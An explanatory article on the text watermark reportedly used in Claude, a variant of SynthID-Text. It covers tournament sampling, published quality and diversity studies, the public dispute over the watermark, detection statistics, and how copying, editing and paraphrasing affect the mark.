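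*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three methods solve versions of the same problem: how to make high-scoring words as likely as possible while limiting the change to the model's probabilities. The green list limits the change for every individual seed. Aaronson's scheme requires only that the changes average to zero across seeds, so a single seed can change the probabilities by any amount. SynthID-Text limits how much each round can change the probabilities produced by the previous round. This helps explain why adding rounds strengthens the mark, since each round favors high-scoring words again within the same limit.

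Confusion between these methods contributed to the dispute over Claude in August. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog *Daring Fireball*, harshly criticised Anthropic's watermark as an adulteration of the text. In another comment under Aaronson's post, a reader traced much of Gruber's understanding to a web page Gruber had linked to. The page demonstrated watermarking with a variant of the green list, with only a brief mention that other methods work differently. The reader thought Gruber's concerns would have been partly justified if Anthropic had used a green list. Aaronson was less forgiving and attributed the criticism to a failure to understand how language models sample words.

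### What Anthropic has confirmed about Claude

Anthropic has confirmed that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which uses a key and "a few words that come before". Anthropic traces the approach to Aaronson's 2022 proposal.

Its post leaves out the settings:

- **The length of the window.** "A few words" could mean four tokens, as in the *Nature* paper, or some other small number. Raschka says that Claude uses the four previous words, but Anthropic has not said so. The length matters because changing one word also changes the seeds for every later position whose window includes it. Desyatirikov tried to measure the window from outside and obtained only an upper limit of 14 tokens, which itself depends on several unproven assumptions.
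- **The number of rounds.** Thirty is the usual figure in the paper. Fewer rounds would give a fainter mark.
- **The number of keys.** Anthropic refers to "our key", but it could use different keys for different models or replace them over time. A detector would then have to try each one.

Anthropic hasn't stated how many candidates compete in each match either. Matches of two are a reasonable inference from its claim that only the source of randomness changes, because larger matches would shift the probabilities even on average. But Anthropic doesn't call Claude's configuration non-distortionary in its post.

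It is also unclear whether Claude's software ever switches the watermark off. Anthropic says the mark "isn't applied" where only one answer is right, as after "2 + 2 =". This may just be a simplified description of the formula, which almost always picks a near-certain word anyway. Or Anthropic could have set an entropy threshold below which Claude samples normally. Nemecek and colleagues include such thresholds among the settings an independent auditor would need to see.

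## Does the watermark change the quality of what Claude writes?

In theory, SynthID-Text does not change the quality of a single reply in its non-distortionary setting. Published tests on other models mostly support this, though one model wrote working code slightly less often. The clearest measured drawback is that answers become more alike when someone asks the same question several times. Anthropic has published no quality figures for Claude.

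### Why a guarantee for one word is not enough

Averaged over seeds, the tournament preserves the model's 60% chance of choosing "overcast", but that guarantee covers only one word. It extends to a whole reply only if every word gets a new seed, and the seed repeats whenever the same four tokens recur.

Suppose a long weather report contains the phrase "today was cold and" twice, and both times the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%. Without a watermark, the same word follows both times in 52% of such reports (0.6² + 0.4²). If the watermark uses the same seed both times, this rises to 58% with a one-round tournament and to well over 90% with 30 rounds. Each occurrence still has a 60% chance of "overcast", but the two choices are no longer independent.

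The effect can also reinforce itself. The same four tokens tend to be followed by the same fifth token. That token completes another window that has occurred before, so the sixth token tends to repeat too. Dathathri and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of bias caused a model to get stuck in repeating loops.

### Repeated context masking

The remedy is called repeated context masking, and Dathathri and colleagues took it from earlier work. The software keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used for watermarking and checks the current window against that list before each new token. If the window is new, the software computes the seed, runs the tournament and adds the window to the list. If the window is on the list, the software draws the token with ordinary randomness and leaves no mark at that position.

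In the weather report, the word after the first "today was cold and" is marked and the word after the second is unmarked. The two choices are independent again, so the chance of getting the same word both times returns to 52%.

The software never uses a seed twice in one reply, so each seed acts as a new random draw, and every token has the probability the model gave it, whatever came before. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so, averaged over keys, any particular reply is exactly as likely with the watermark as without it. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-sequence non-distortion. It means that someone who reads one reply without the key can't tell whether it is watermarked.

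The masked positions carry no watermark, which matters most in very repetitive text. Developers have to decide what counts as a repeat. According to Desyatirikov, the public reference software starts every reply with an empty list of windows, so a phrase copied from the user's prompt counts as new. A company could instead start the list with the prompt's windows. Anthropic has not disclosed its masking rules for Claude.

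### Why repeated answers become more alike

The list normally lasts for only one reply. If a user asks the same question again, the software starts a new list and reuses many of the same seeds.

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) distinguishes three levels of guarantee, covering a single token, a single generated text and many generated texts. Methods that derive their seeds from the preceding tokens can reach the second level but not the third, because possible seeds are limited and a model that generates enough text will eventually reuse them.

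This happens because the watermark preserves the model's probabilities only on average over keys. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a given key, the model has less choice on average, or the same amount. In the weather example, the original 60–40 choice has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and after one round the average over the four possible pairs of g-values is 0.88 bits. A user whose requests all use the same key gets the narrower choice each time.

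Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, tested several watermarks on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, asking for ten answers to each question at temperature 1. In one test, the models reasoned before answering general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. With SynthID-Text, all ten responses, including the reasoning, were identical for 27.1% of the questions, compared with about 0.5% with two methods that keep the ten responses fully independent.

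The responses often diverge after the first few different words, but fixed phrases can lead them back to the same seed. If every response ends with something like "So the final answer is", the four tokens before the answer are the same each time, and so is the seed, whatever came earlier in the response. Guo and colleagues call these places "template funnels".

This matters to developers who ask a model the same question ten times and take the most common answer, expecting random mistakes to cancel out. If the ten answers are just one answer repeated, taking the most common one adds nothing. On TriviaQA, SynthID-Text lowered the accuracy of the majority answer by 3.7 percentage points. Across all the tasks in the study, the chance that at least one of the ten answers was right fell by 4.4 points. Developers also treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the model is unsure, and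 the watermark made that sign less reliable.

Aaronson's method did worse in the same tests. It produced ten identical responses for 67.2% of the questions and lowered majority-vote accuracy by 6.1 points. Dathathri and colleagues had also found that SynthID-Text keeps more variety than Aaronson's method at the same watermark strength.

There are ways to avoid the problem, but they make the mark harder to detect. The software could keep one list of windows for all ten responses, which would make them independent. When Guo and colleagues tried this with one of their models on mathematics problems, the ten responses shared so many phrases that only 53% of the tokens they would otherwise have counted still carried the mark. A company could also use a different key for each response, but its detector would then have to try every key, which raises the risk of a chance match. Dathathri and colleagues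 used a separate list for each response in most of their experiments and acknowledge that this reduces variety between responses. Google uses this configuration in Gemini.

Anthropic has not disclosed how it handles repeated requests and does not discuss the similarity of repeated answers in its post. If Claude uses the published configuration, someone who sends the same request for a slogan ten times will probably get fewer distinct slogans than before the watermark. Asking for ten slogans in one message avoids the problem because the guarantee covers everything in a single reply.

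### The setting that trades quality for a stronger mark

In SynthID-Text's distortionary setting, more than two candidates compete in each match. This setting changes the model's probabilities even on average, so masking can't protect quality.

The effect is easiest to see where only one word is right. Suppose that after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9% and a wrong word 0.1%. With two candidates per match, the wrong word still appears once in 1,000 times on average. With three, a single round raises that to about once in 800, and further rounds raise it more. This happens because a larger match gives an unlikely word more chances to enter, and one entry is enough to win if the word has the better g-value.

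Dathathri and colleagues tested how the stronger mark affects the quality of 200-token texts. They measured quality by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. For the same change in perplexity, SynthID-Text's distortionary setting was much easier to detect than a green-list watermark.

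The effect on Claude's writing depends partly on a setting that Anthropic hasn't published, although its description of the watermark suggests it uses the non-distortionary setting.

### Google's tests

Google tested the non-distortionary setting on real users before adopting it in Gemini. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark. Users could rate each response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

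This is by far the largest test of a text watermark's effect on readers, and random assignment makes it a fair comparison. It is good evidence that the watermark did not cause failures that ordinary users would notice, such as loops or nonsense. It is much weaker evidence about style, because few people would give a response a thumbs-down over one slightly off adjective. The rates also cover only the responses that users chose to rate. Both rates are shares of the same total number of clicks, so a rise in one means a fall in the other, and the two figures should be read as one result.

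In the second test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers, both written by Gemma 7B, to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions that need explanations several sentences long. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, whether or not ties were counted. Dathathri and colleagues published these answers and ratings, so outsiders can reanalyse them, which is not possible for the Gemini experiment. They also found no significant change in perplexity or in scores on standard tests of ability.

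The watermark also had little effect on speed. It slowed Gemma 7B by 0.57%, about twice as much as Aaronson's method (0.26%) or the green list (0.28%). The model takes between 15 and 16 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, so the watermark adds less than a tenth of a second.

### An independent test on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University ran their own test in 2026, using the public SynthID-Text software in its non-distortionary setting on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

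Any two runs of a language model produce different texts, so a difference between a marked and an unmarked answer is weak evidence that the watermark changed anything. Nemecek and colleagues therefore generated three answers to each prompt: one with the watermark, one without it but with the same seed for the model's ordinary randomness, and one without it and with a different seed. The difference between the two unmarked answers shows how much the text varies without the watermark, which gives a baseline for judging the watermark's effect.

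They used 500 open-ended questions for prose and 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem. Before the runs, they decided how small a difference had to be for the results to count as equivalent. For prose, they measured perplexity and had another language model compare each pair of marked and unmarked answers, without labels, once in each order. For code, they checked how many programs passed their tests.

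| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Counted as equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity change with the watermark | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) | within 5% |
| Perplexity change with a different seed | 0.0% (−1.9 to +2.0) | +1.5% (−1.3 to +4.3) | – |
| Share of comparisons won by marked text | 50.1% (48.4 to 51.8) | 51.5% (49.0 to 54.0) | 45% to 55% |
| Programs that passed, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% | – |
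| Programs that passed, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% | – |
| Difference in pass rate, in points | +0.4 (−1.4 to +2.1) | −3.1 (excludes zero, extends just past −5) | within 5 points |

*The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.*

The prose results are reassuring. On Llama, changing the seed altered the perplexity more than adding the watermark did. The judging model rated most pairs as ties. Marked and unmarked answers were also as similar in meaning as two unmarked answers were, according to a separate measure.

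The code results are less clear. On Gemma the watermark made no measurable difference. On Llama it lowered the score by 3.1 points, or about 110 fewer working programs out of 3,640. The confidence interval extends slightly past the limit Nemecek and colleagues had set, so they did not establish equivalence by their own standard. Changing the seed produced no comparable drop.

In theory, the non-distortionary setting should cause no such drop when results are averaged over many keys. The drop might come from using one particular key. Programs repeat the same short sequences, so if a key happens to make a worse continuation of a common sequence more likely, the error can recur across many problems. Repeating the test with several keys would show whether this is the cause.

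Even so, one model lost three points and the other lost none, which is much less than many users feared in August. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that code is mainly a problem for the company trying to detect the mark, since detection on these programs was close to chance.

The evidence of harm is stronger for other watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study in which a watermark that alters the probabilities made more programs fail when it was applied to every token. Limiting it to high-entropy tokens largely solved the problem. Desyatirikov mentions research in which watermarks lowered performance on practical tasks or made models worse at following instructions. At least some of that work concerns methods like the green list, so the results don't carry over directly to non-distortionary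 watermarks.

Both models in the Nemecek test are far smaller than Claude, all the prompts were in English, and no human judged the prose. Nobody has published a comparable test on fiction, poetry or speeches, where small differences in wording matter most.

### What Anthropic has reported about Claude

Anthropic wrote in August that it had seen no impact "on the content, level of creativity, or readability of Claude's text" in internal testing. It gave no figures and did not describe the prompts, the judges or the size of the test. Its only other evidence on quality comes from Google's two experiments.

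The statement may well be true, since it agrees with the theory and with most of the published results. But readers have to take Anthropic's word for it, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on a current Claude model without access to the same model with no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues argue that Anthropic could supply matched sets of marked and unmarked answers just by changing a setting.

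### The objection from writing

Many writers objected to the watermark for reasons that these tests barely address. Gruber made the fullest case in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on Daring Fireball. His premise is that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity" express a similar idea, but a careful writer would have a reason to prefer one. Gruber wants a language model to choose the most precise word every time.

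Gruber accepts that a model can't write perfectly, because better writing takes more time and computing power. Users also benefit from speed and low cost, so they might choose these compromises themselves, but a watermark serves someone else. He finds it offensive that anything except his own needs should influence text that a tool writes for him, even in a private conversation that nobody else will read.

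Gruber also points out that Anthropic treats code differently, because code often has to be exact. He thinks good prose has to be just as exact, but that the damage is easier to overlook because readers can still make sense of a badly chosen word, whereas a badly written program fails to run. He considers the Gemini ratings worthless as a measure of that damage, because users won't click thumbs-down over a slightly worse word choice, such as a chatbot naming mango and bananas as its favourite tropical fruits when pineapple would have been better.

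In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber answers some critics who assumed he didn't know that language models choose words at random. He writes that models use randomness because always taking the top-scoring word produces worse prose. The watermark's randomness has a different purpose, so he expects it to make the writing at least slightly worse. He says he is open to being proven wrong and would like to see examples.

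404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that the people who rated the text in Google's experiments were chatbot users who paid little attention to writing as a craft. It cites two answers from the side-by-side test, one with "respiratory failure" and the other with "cessation of breathing". Raters had no overall preference between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, but the two phrases differ in tone, and an author would choose between them deliberately.

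### The reply that the choice was random already

The usual reply is that an unmarked model doesn't choose its words deliberately either. Goedecke, in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, takes a case where Claude gives "overcast" an 80% probability and "grey" 20%. Users get "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark. There was no original text, "only ever a cloud of probabilities" in Aaronson's words, so the watermark can't have replaced an original "overcast" with something worse, as the critics imagine it did.

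The programmer Daniel Jalkut, a friend of Gruber's, argues in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that steering the choice among acceptable words is as likely to improve a sentence as to spoil it, because the most probable word is not always the best one.

Alex Meiburg makes the argument in a comment on Aaronson's post. Suppose two copies of a model each write the next sentence, and a coin toss decides which one to keep. The result is no worse than if one copy had written it. When one sentence has an even number of words and the other an odd number, heads can mean keeping the even one and tails the odd one, and the chances are still equal. The coin can then be replaced with a secret rule so complicated that its results look random. The quality stays the same, but someone who knows the rule can check whether the sentences follow it.

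This reply refutes Gruber's claim that the watermark must make text worse "by definition". It also answers his point about purpose, at least for quality, because neither the key nor an ordinary random number generator is designed to improve prose. Randomness helps because it lets words appear in the proportions the model has learned, and those proportions stay the same whether the numbers come from an ordinary generator or from a key.

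Anthropic wrote that the choice between "overcast" and "grey" usually "doesn't matter much to the reader", which invited the criticism that it treats words as interchangeable. A stronger argument is that even if the choice matters a great deal, the watermark makes neither word more likely on average. The objection that nobody chose the word with care applies just as much to unmarked text. The 404 Media article comes close to saying so when it admits that the real problem is AI-generated text altogether.

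The reply is weaker when people use Claude more than once. If everyone gets text generated with the same key, the watermark favors the same words after a given phrase for all of them, and people who read a lot of Claude's writing will see the same choices more often than chance would produce. The loss of variety also affects users who care about wording as much as Gruber does. Asking a model for several drafts and keeping the best one is a good way to get better prose, but it works less well when the drafts resemble each other.

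The reply also assumes that Claude uses the non-distortionary setting. Settling whether it does would take many matched pairs, rather than the separate examples of good marked text that Gruber asked for, since a model can write a good sentence under either setting.

Even if the quality is identical, Gruber says he would still object to the purpose of a mark that a company applies "secretly, behind users' backs" and that only the company can read. Ted, another commenter under Aaronson's post, replied that Claude's text has never depended on the user's needs alone, because AI companies also shape it through their choice of training data, later training and safety filters. That is true, but many of those measures aim to make the answers better or safer for the reader. The watermark doesn't improve the answer for the reader, and instead benefits people who later want to know where the text came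 from.

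## How is the mark detected, and how much text does that take?

A detector uses the key to recompute the g-values of the words in a text, then checks whether their average is higher than chance would produce. The amount of text it needs depends on how much choice the model had at each word. In published tests of SynthID-Text on other models, detectors recognised between 56% and 85% of marked prose passages of 400 tokens, but could barely tell marked programs from unmarked ones. Anthropic has published no detection rates for Claude.

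### Scoring a text

The detector first splits the text into the same tokens the model uses. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to recompute each token's seed and g-values. The simplest score that Dathathri and colleagues describe is the average of all these values:

Score = (1 / mT) × Σ g(t, r)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of tournament rounds, and g(t, r) is the g-value of token t in round r. The sum runs over every token and every round. In the earlier three-round example, "overcast" had g-values of 1, 0 and 1, so it adds 2 out of a possible 3 to the sum.

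Checking takes very little computation, because the detector needs neither Claude nor the prompt. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a rival watermark from Meta that builds on Aaronson's scheme. Its basic detector, which also works without a language model, took 0.007 milliseconds per token, or less than a hundredth of a second for a 1,000-token essay.

If the same five tokens occur ten times in a text, the fifth token has the same g-values each time, so counting every occurrence would count one chance match ten times. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of window and token only once.

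### Setting the threshold

In unmarked text, g-values behave like coin tosses and average 0.5. Marked text has a higher average. Both averages vary by chance from text to text, so the operator must choose a threshold above which a text counts as marked.

Raising the detector's threshold lowers the false-positive rate (the share of unmarked texts it wrongly flags), but also lowers the true-positive rate (the share of marked texts it catches). Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the resulting true-positive rate.

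For the plain average, Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the threshold as

threshold = 0.5 + z / (2√(mT))

where z is 2.33 for a false-positive rate of 1% and 3.72 for 0.01%. The threshold moves closer to 0.5 as the text gets longer, because the average of many coin tosses rarely strays far from one half.

An operator can also set the threshold by experiment. Dathathri and colleagues scored human-written answers to questions from ELI5 and set the threshold so that 1% of those answers scored above it.

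### An example with one round

Suppose the tournament has a single round and every token is a choice between a word with a probability of 0.6 and one with 0.4. The software draws two candidates, which are the same word with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In that case the winner has a g-value of 1 half the time. If the candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both words scored 0, so its chance is three quarters. For any set of probabilities, this gives

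average g-value = ½ + (1 − Σp²) / 4

The 60–40 choice therefore averages 0.62, which is 0.12 above the average for unmarked text. Over 100 tokens, the average of an unmarked text has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the difference is 2.4 standard deviations. About one unmarked text in a hundred would score that high by chance.

This table applies the threshold formula to longer texts and to a stricter false-positive rate:

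| Length | Marked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Marked texts detected at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 53% | 9% |
| 200 tokens | 86% | 37% |
| 400 tokens | 99.5% | 87% |

A teacher who might accuse a student of cheating would want something like the right-hand column, where a detector needs about twice as much text to reach the same detection rate.

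In real text, the choice is rarely this even at every word. If only one token in five is a 60–40 choice and the others are certain, the average falls to 0.524. The excess shrinks to a fifth, but the chance variation at a given length stays the same. Since that variation shrinks only with the square root of the length, the detector needs 25 times as much text. An excess of 2.4 standard deviations now takes 2,500 tokens, or nearly 1,900 English words.

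Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. In the weather example with four words, the excess is 0.149 at a temperature of 1 and 0.098 at 0.5, so detection at the lower temperature takes about 2.3 times as much text.

Pasting marked text into a long unmarked document dilutes the mark in the same way. Sander and colleagues put 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia articles of different lengths. When the detector scored the whole document, the result was no longer significant at the 1% level beyond about 4,000 tokens. A detector that searched for marked stretches still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. This kind of search needs a stricter threshold, because testing many stretches makes a chance match more likely, and it failed when the researchers split the marked text into five pieces of about 80 tokens. These figures are for Meta's watermark, but dilution weakens SynthID-Text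 for the same reason.

### Why extra rounds help less and less

Each additional round gives the detector another g-value to check for every token. In the 60–40 example, the average excess is 0.120 in the first round, 0.106 in the second and 0.094 in the third. Over 100 tokens, the combined evidence rises from 2.4 standard deviations with one round to 3.2 with two and 3.7 with three.

The gain shrinks because each round leaves less choice for the next. By the late rounds, the winning word's g-values are nearly random, so including them in a plain average adds noise.

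Omidi and colleagues proved that, with the plain average, detection improves up to a certain number of rounds and then gets worse. They tested this on 100-token answers from Gemma 7B at a false-positive rate of 1%. The true-positive rate was 4% with one round, 88% with 28 rounds and only 1% with 100 rounds, which is no better than chance. Added noise alone doesn't seem to explain a drop that large, because by the threshold formula about 30% of the marked texts should still have been detected at 100 rounds.

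The 4% figure also indicates how much choice real text contains. It corresponds to an average excess of 0.03 to 0.04 in the first round, about what a 60–40 choice at every third or fourth token would produce. The assumption of one token in five was therefore fairly close for this small model.

### Short passages, facts and sums

The formula explains most of the limits that Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic warns in its post that detection "doesn't work well on small samples", and in its help article it lists very short passages among the texts that may carry no detectable mark. A three-sentence reply has perhaps 60 tokens. Even if a third of them were 60–40 choices, one round would give an excess of only about 0.6 standard deviations, which could easily occur by chance. Thirty rounds would help, but not enough to make such a reply reliably detectable.

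The excess is even smaller when a fact determines the next word. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99.9% after "Principia" and one other word has the remaining 0.1%, the excess at that position is 0.0005. A text made up entirely of such choices would need nearly six million tokens to reach 2.4 standard deviations in one round. The same applies to the "4" after "2 + 2 =". A factual article is easier to detect than such a text because many of the words around the names and dates could have been different, and those words supply almost all the evidence.

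The mark may be harder to detect in text from newer models for the same reason. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Researchers have measured detection mainly on models much smaller than Claude, so a passage by Claude may need to be longer than those tests suggest.

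### What researchers have measured on prose

All results below are for SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The models answered questions from ELI5, except in the Nemecek tests.

| Test | Model | Scoring method | Length | Marked texts detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dathathri and colleagues | Gemma 7B, temperature 0.7 | Trained detector | 400 tokens | 85% |
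| Omidi and colleagues | Gemma 7B, temperature 1 | Plain average | 100 tokens | 88% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Plain average | 200 tokens | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Plain average | 400 tokens | 59% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain average | 200 tokens | 39% |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Plain average | 400 tokens | 56% |

Omidi and colleagues detected the mark slightly more often than Dathathri and colleagues did, with a quarter of the text and a simpler scoring method. The most likely reason is that Omidi and colleagues generated their text at a higher temperature. A figure such as "400 tokens" therefore means little without the model and its settings.

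Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme, which reached 73% in the 400-token test. The advantage was largest at low temperatures and mostly disappeared when entropy was high. At 50 tokens, their detector identified at most about 30% of marked texts.

Sander and colleagues found the opposite. A watermark based on Aaronson's scheme was consistently easier to detect than SynthID-Text when both allowed the same variety of answers. They used at most 20 tournament rounds and a plain statistical test, while Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds and a trained detector. Each team tested SynthID-Text in a way that suited its argument, and the ranking probably depends on those choices.

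Nemecek and colleagues measured detection on the same outputs they had used to compare quality. They set a new threshold for each length so that longer passages wouldn't benefit from a looser standard. Their figures are the least encouraging for prose. On these two models, a detector missed 61% of marked answers at 200 tokens, which casts doubt on the Code of Practice's limit, since it assumes basic reliability from that length.

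Doubling the length also helped less than the simple theory predicts. If every answer offered the same amount of choice, a detector that recognised 39% at 200 tokens should have recognised about 70% at 400. It recognised only 56% to 59%, which suggests that the amount of choice varies a lot between answers. Some offer enough for the mark to be detected quickly, while others remain hard to detect even at twice the length.

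Nemecek and colleagues also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means marked text always scores higher. For full-length prose, the AUROC was 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama.

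The evidence on other languages is mixed. Dathathri and colleagues report consistent performance across languages, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages that found watermarks easier to detect in some than in others.

### What they have measured on code

The AUROC on programs was 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, so the detector did only slightly better than guessing. It stayed close to chance at every program length.

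Low entropy is one reason the watermark can be hard to detect. Between 25% and 31% of programs came out identical with and without the watermark, so no scoring method could tell the two versions apart.

The programs were also short. Fewer than one in a hundred of those written by Gemma reached 200 tokens. They answered benchmark problems, many of which ask for a single function with a fixed name and purpose. An application that Claude Code writes over several hours can run to many thousands of tokens, and its comments, variable names and design give the model more choices. The mark may be detectable in such an application, but nobody has published a test on programs of that size.

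### Detectors that learn from examples

The plain average gives every g-value the same weight, although the early rounds carry more of the mark. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a weighted average, and for most of their results they used a trained detector that estimates the probability that a text is marked.

The trained detector starts with an assumption about how common marked text is, then adjusts the odds with each g-value. In a round where the two candidates are the same word 52% of the time, as in the 60–40 example, a g-value of 1 multiplies the odds that the text is marked by 1.24, and a 0 multiplies them by 0.76. In a late round where the candidates are the same word 98% of the time, the multipliers are only 1.01 and 0.99. The detector doesn't have access to the model's real probabilities, so it learns typical values from samples of marked and unmarked text.

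The trained detector solves the problem of useless late rounds. In tests by Omidi and colleagues, it improved as rounds were added and then levelled off, while the plain average got worse.

Sander and colleagues chose not to use it, arguing that it doesn't control the false-positive rate and doesn't generalize well across kinds of text. An operator can get around the first problem by running the detector on random g-values to see how often it would flag an unmarked text of a given length. This works because the g-values of unmarked text are like coin tosses, whatever the subject.

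The probability itself is harder to trust. A detector trained on equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts assumes even odds that a text is marked, which would be a poor assumption for a pile of essays when only a few came from Claude. Anthropic says its key can be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text, but it hasn't explained how it calculates that likelihood.

A detector can also get more evidence from the same text by giving more weight to positions where the model that wrote it had more choice of words. Sander and colleagues estimate this choice, or entropy, with a small language model. In their main comparison of detectors, unmarked text had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring as high as the typical marked text under ordinary scoring. Weighting by entropy lowered that chance to about 1 in 1.6 million. This method requires the detector to run a language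 model, though a much smaller one than the model that wrote the text.

He et al. compared the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, with what chance would produce. One such test, a chi-squared test, missed 2.9% of marked texts, while the best existing method missed 15.1%. The texts were 400 tokens long and written at a temperature of 0.3 with Aaronson's watermark. Part of the improvement came from repetition, which is common at low temperatures. SynthID-Text leaves repeated windows unmarked, so the improvement could be smaller for Claude.

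### When a detector declines to answer

Dathathri and colleagues gave their detector the option to abstain when a text's score is inconclusive, which lets the operator reach a chosen error rate on the remaining texts. In their test, the detector had to catch 95% of the marked texts it judged while wrongly flagging only 1% of the unmarked ones. Google's released detector labels each text watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain.

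In the one-round example, suppose a detector for 100-token texts labels a text "marked" if it scores above 0.616, as 1% of unmarked texts do, and "unmarked" if it scores below 0.540, as 5% of marked texts do. Scores in between are labeled "uncertain", which happens for about 42% of marked texts and 20% of unmarked ones. At 200 tokens, with thresholds chosen in the same way, these shares fall to about 9% and 3%.

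Abstaining is sensible when a wrong answer could harm someone, but it makes the reported accuracy easy to misread. A detector can have a reported true-positive rate of 95% and still give no answer on a large share of the short texts people submit. Comparing detectors therefore requires the abstention rate at each text length as well as the error rates.

### Is the watermark faint in code, or switched off?

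Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether the mark in code weakens where there is little choice of what to write next, as the formula predicts, or Claude's software turns it off below some entropy threshold.

The difference hardly matters for near-certain tokens, because an excess of 0.0005 adds almost nothing to the evidence for a watermark. It would matter more if Anthropic had set the threshold higher. A choice between words with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits and an excess of 0.045 in one round, more than a third of the excess from a 60–40 choice. A long program might contain hundreds of such choices, and a threshold of half a bit would leave them all unmarked.

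A threshold would also complicate detection, because the text alone doesn't show which tokens the software skipped. The detector could score every token, which adds noise, or use another language model to estimate which ones were skipped.

Nemecek and colleagues argue that a company has strong reasons to switch the watermark off in code, because a cruder watermark led to more faulty programs and SynthID-Text's gentler setting left the watermark in code almost undetectable. The concern about faulty programs is weaker for Claude if it uses the non-distortionary setting.

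They also write that the law requires code to be detectable, just like other text. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, Anthropic could leave source code unmarked without breaching the AI Act. The guidelines don't exempt the explanations Claude writes around the code in a chat, which contain far more of the choices a detector can measure than the code does.

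## Does the mark survive copying, editing and translation?

Copying and pasting leaves Claude's watermark intact. Light editing weakens it but often leaves enough to detect, and a full rewrite removes it, as Anthropic says. Translating the text with another tool also removes it. When researchers paraphrased texts of up to 200 tokens that another model had marked with SynthID-Text, the share their detector recognised fell from 87% to 6%. Anthropic has published no comparable figures for Claude.

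### Copying and reformatting

The watermark is a pattern in the sequence of words. Pasting a paragraph keeps the same words in the same order, so a detector computes the same seeds and g-values from the copy as from the original. Changing the font, the page layout or the program that displays the text doesn't affect the watermark, and neither does losing a file's metadata. Someone who retyped a page of Claude's prose without a mistake would also reproduce it.

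An excerpt keeps nearly all of its watermark. The detector can't score the excerpt's first four tokens if the words before them are missing, but those tokens are only 1% of a 400-token quotation.

Some formatting affects detection because the model writes it as text. Chat models usually produce headings and bold type with symbols such as # and *, which the app then hides. If copying removes those symbols, the detector can't correctly score the few tokens after each gap. A word processor that replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones has a similar effect. These losses are small in ordinary prose but could add up in an answer full of headings and bullet points.

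### What one changed word does

In the published method, each token's score depends on that token and the four before it. Suppose Claude writes "The weather today was cold and overcast, so we stayed at home", with each word and the comma as one token, and an editor changes "cold" to "damp". The edit spoils the scores of "damp" and the next four tokens: "and", "overcast", the comma and "so". The score of "we" is unaffected, because the four tokens before it are unchanged.

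Inserting a token also spoils five scores, and deleting one spoils the four after the gap. Changing "grey" to "gray" spoils as many scores as substituting a different word, because the two spellings are hashed as different tokens.

The g-values at the spoiled positions are as random as coin tosses, so they weaken the evidence that Claude wrote the text but aren't evidence against it.

If an editor changes a share e of the tokens at random, and the window is H tokens long, the share of positions that stay readable is

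readable share = (1 − e)^(H + 1)

With a four-token window, changing 5% of the tokens leaves about 77% of positions readable, and changing 20% leaves about 33%. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of Claude's window, and Desyatirikov could only estimate an upper limit of 14 tokens, so the table includes other lengths.

| Tokens changed | 1-token window | 3-token window | 4-token window | 14-token window |
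| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 77% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 59% | 21% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 33% | 4% |

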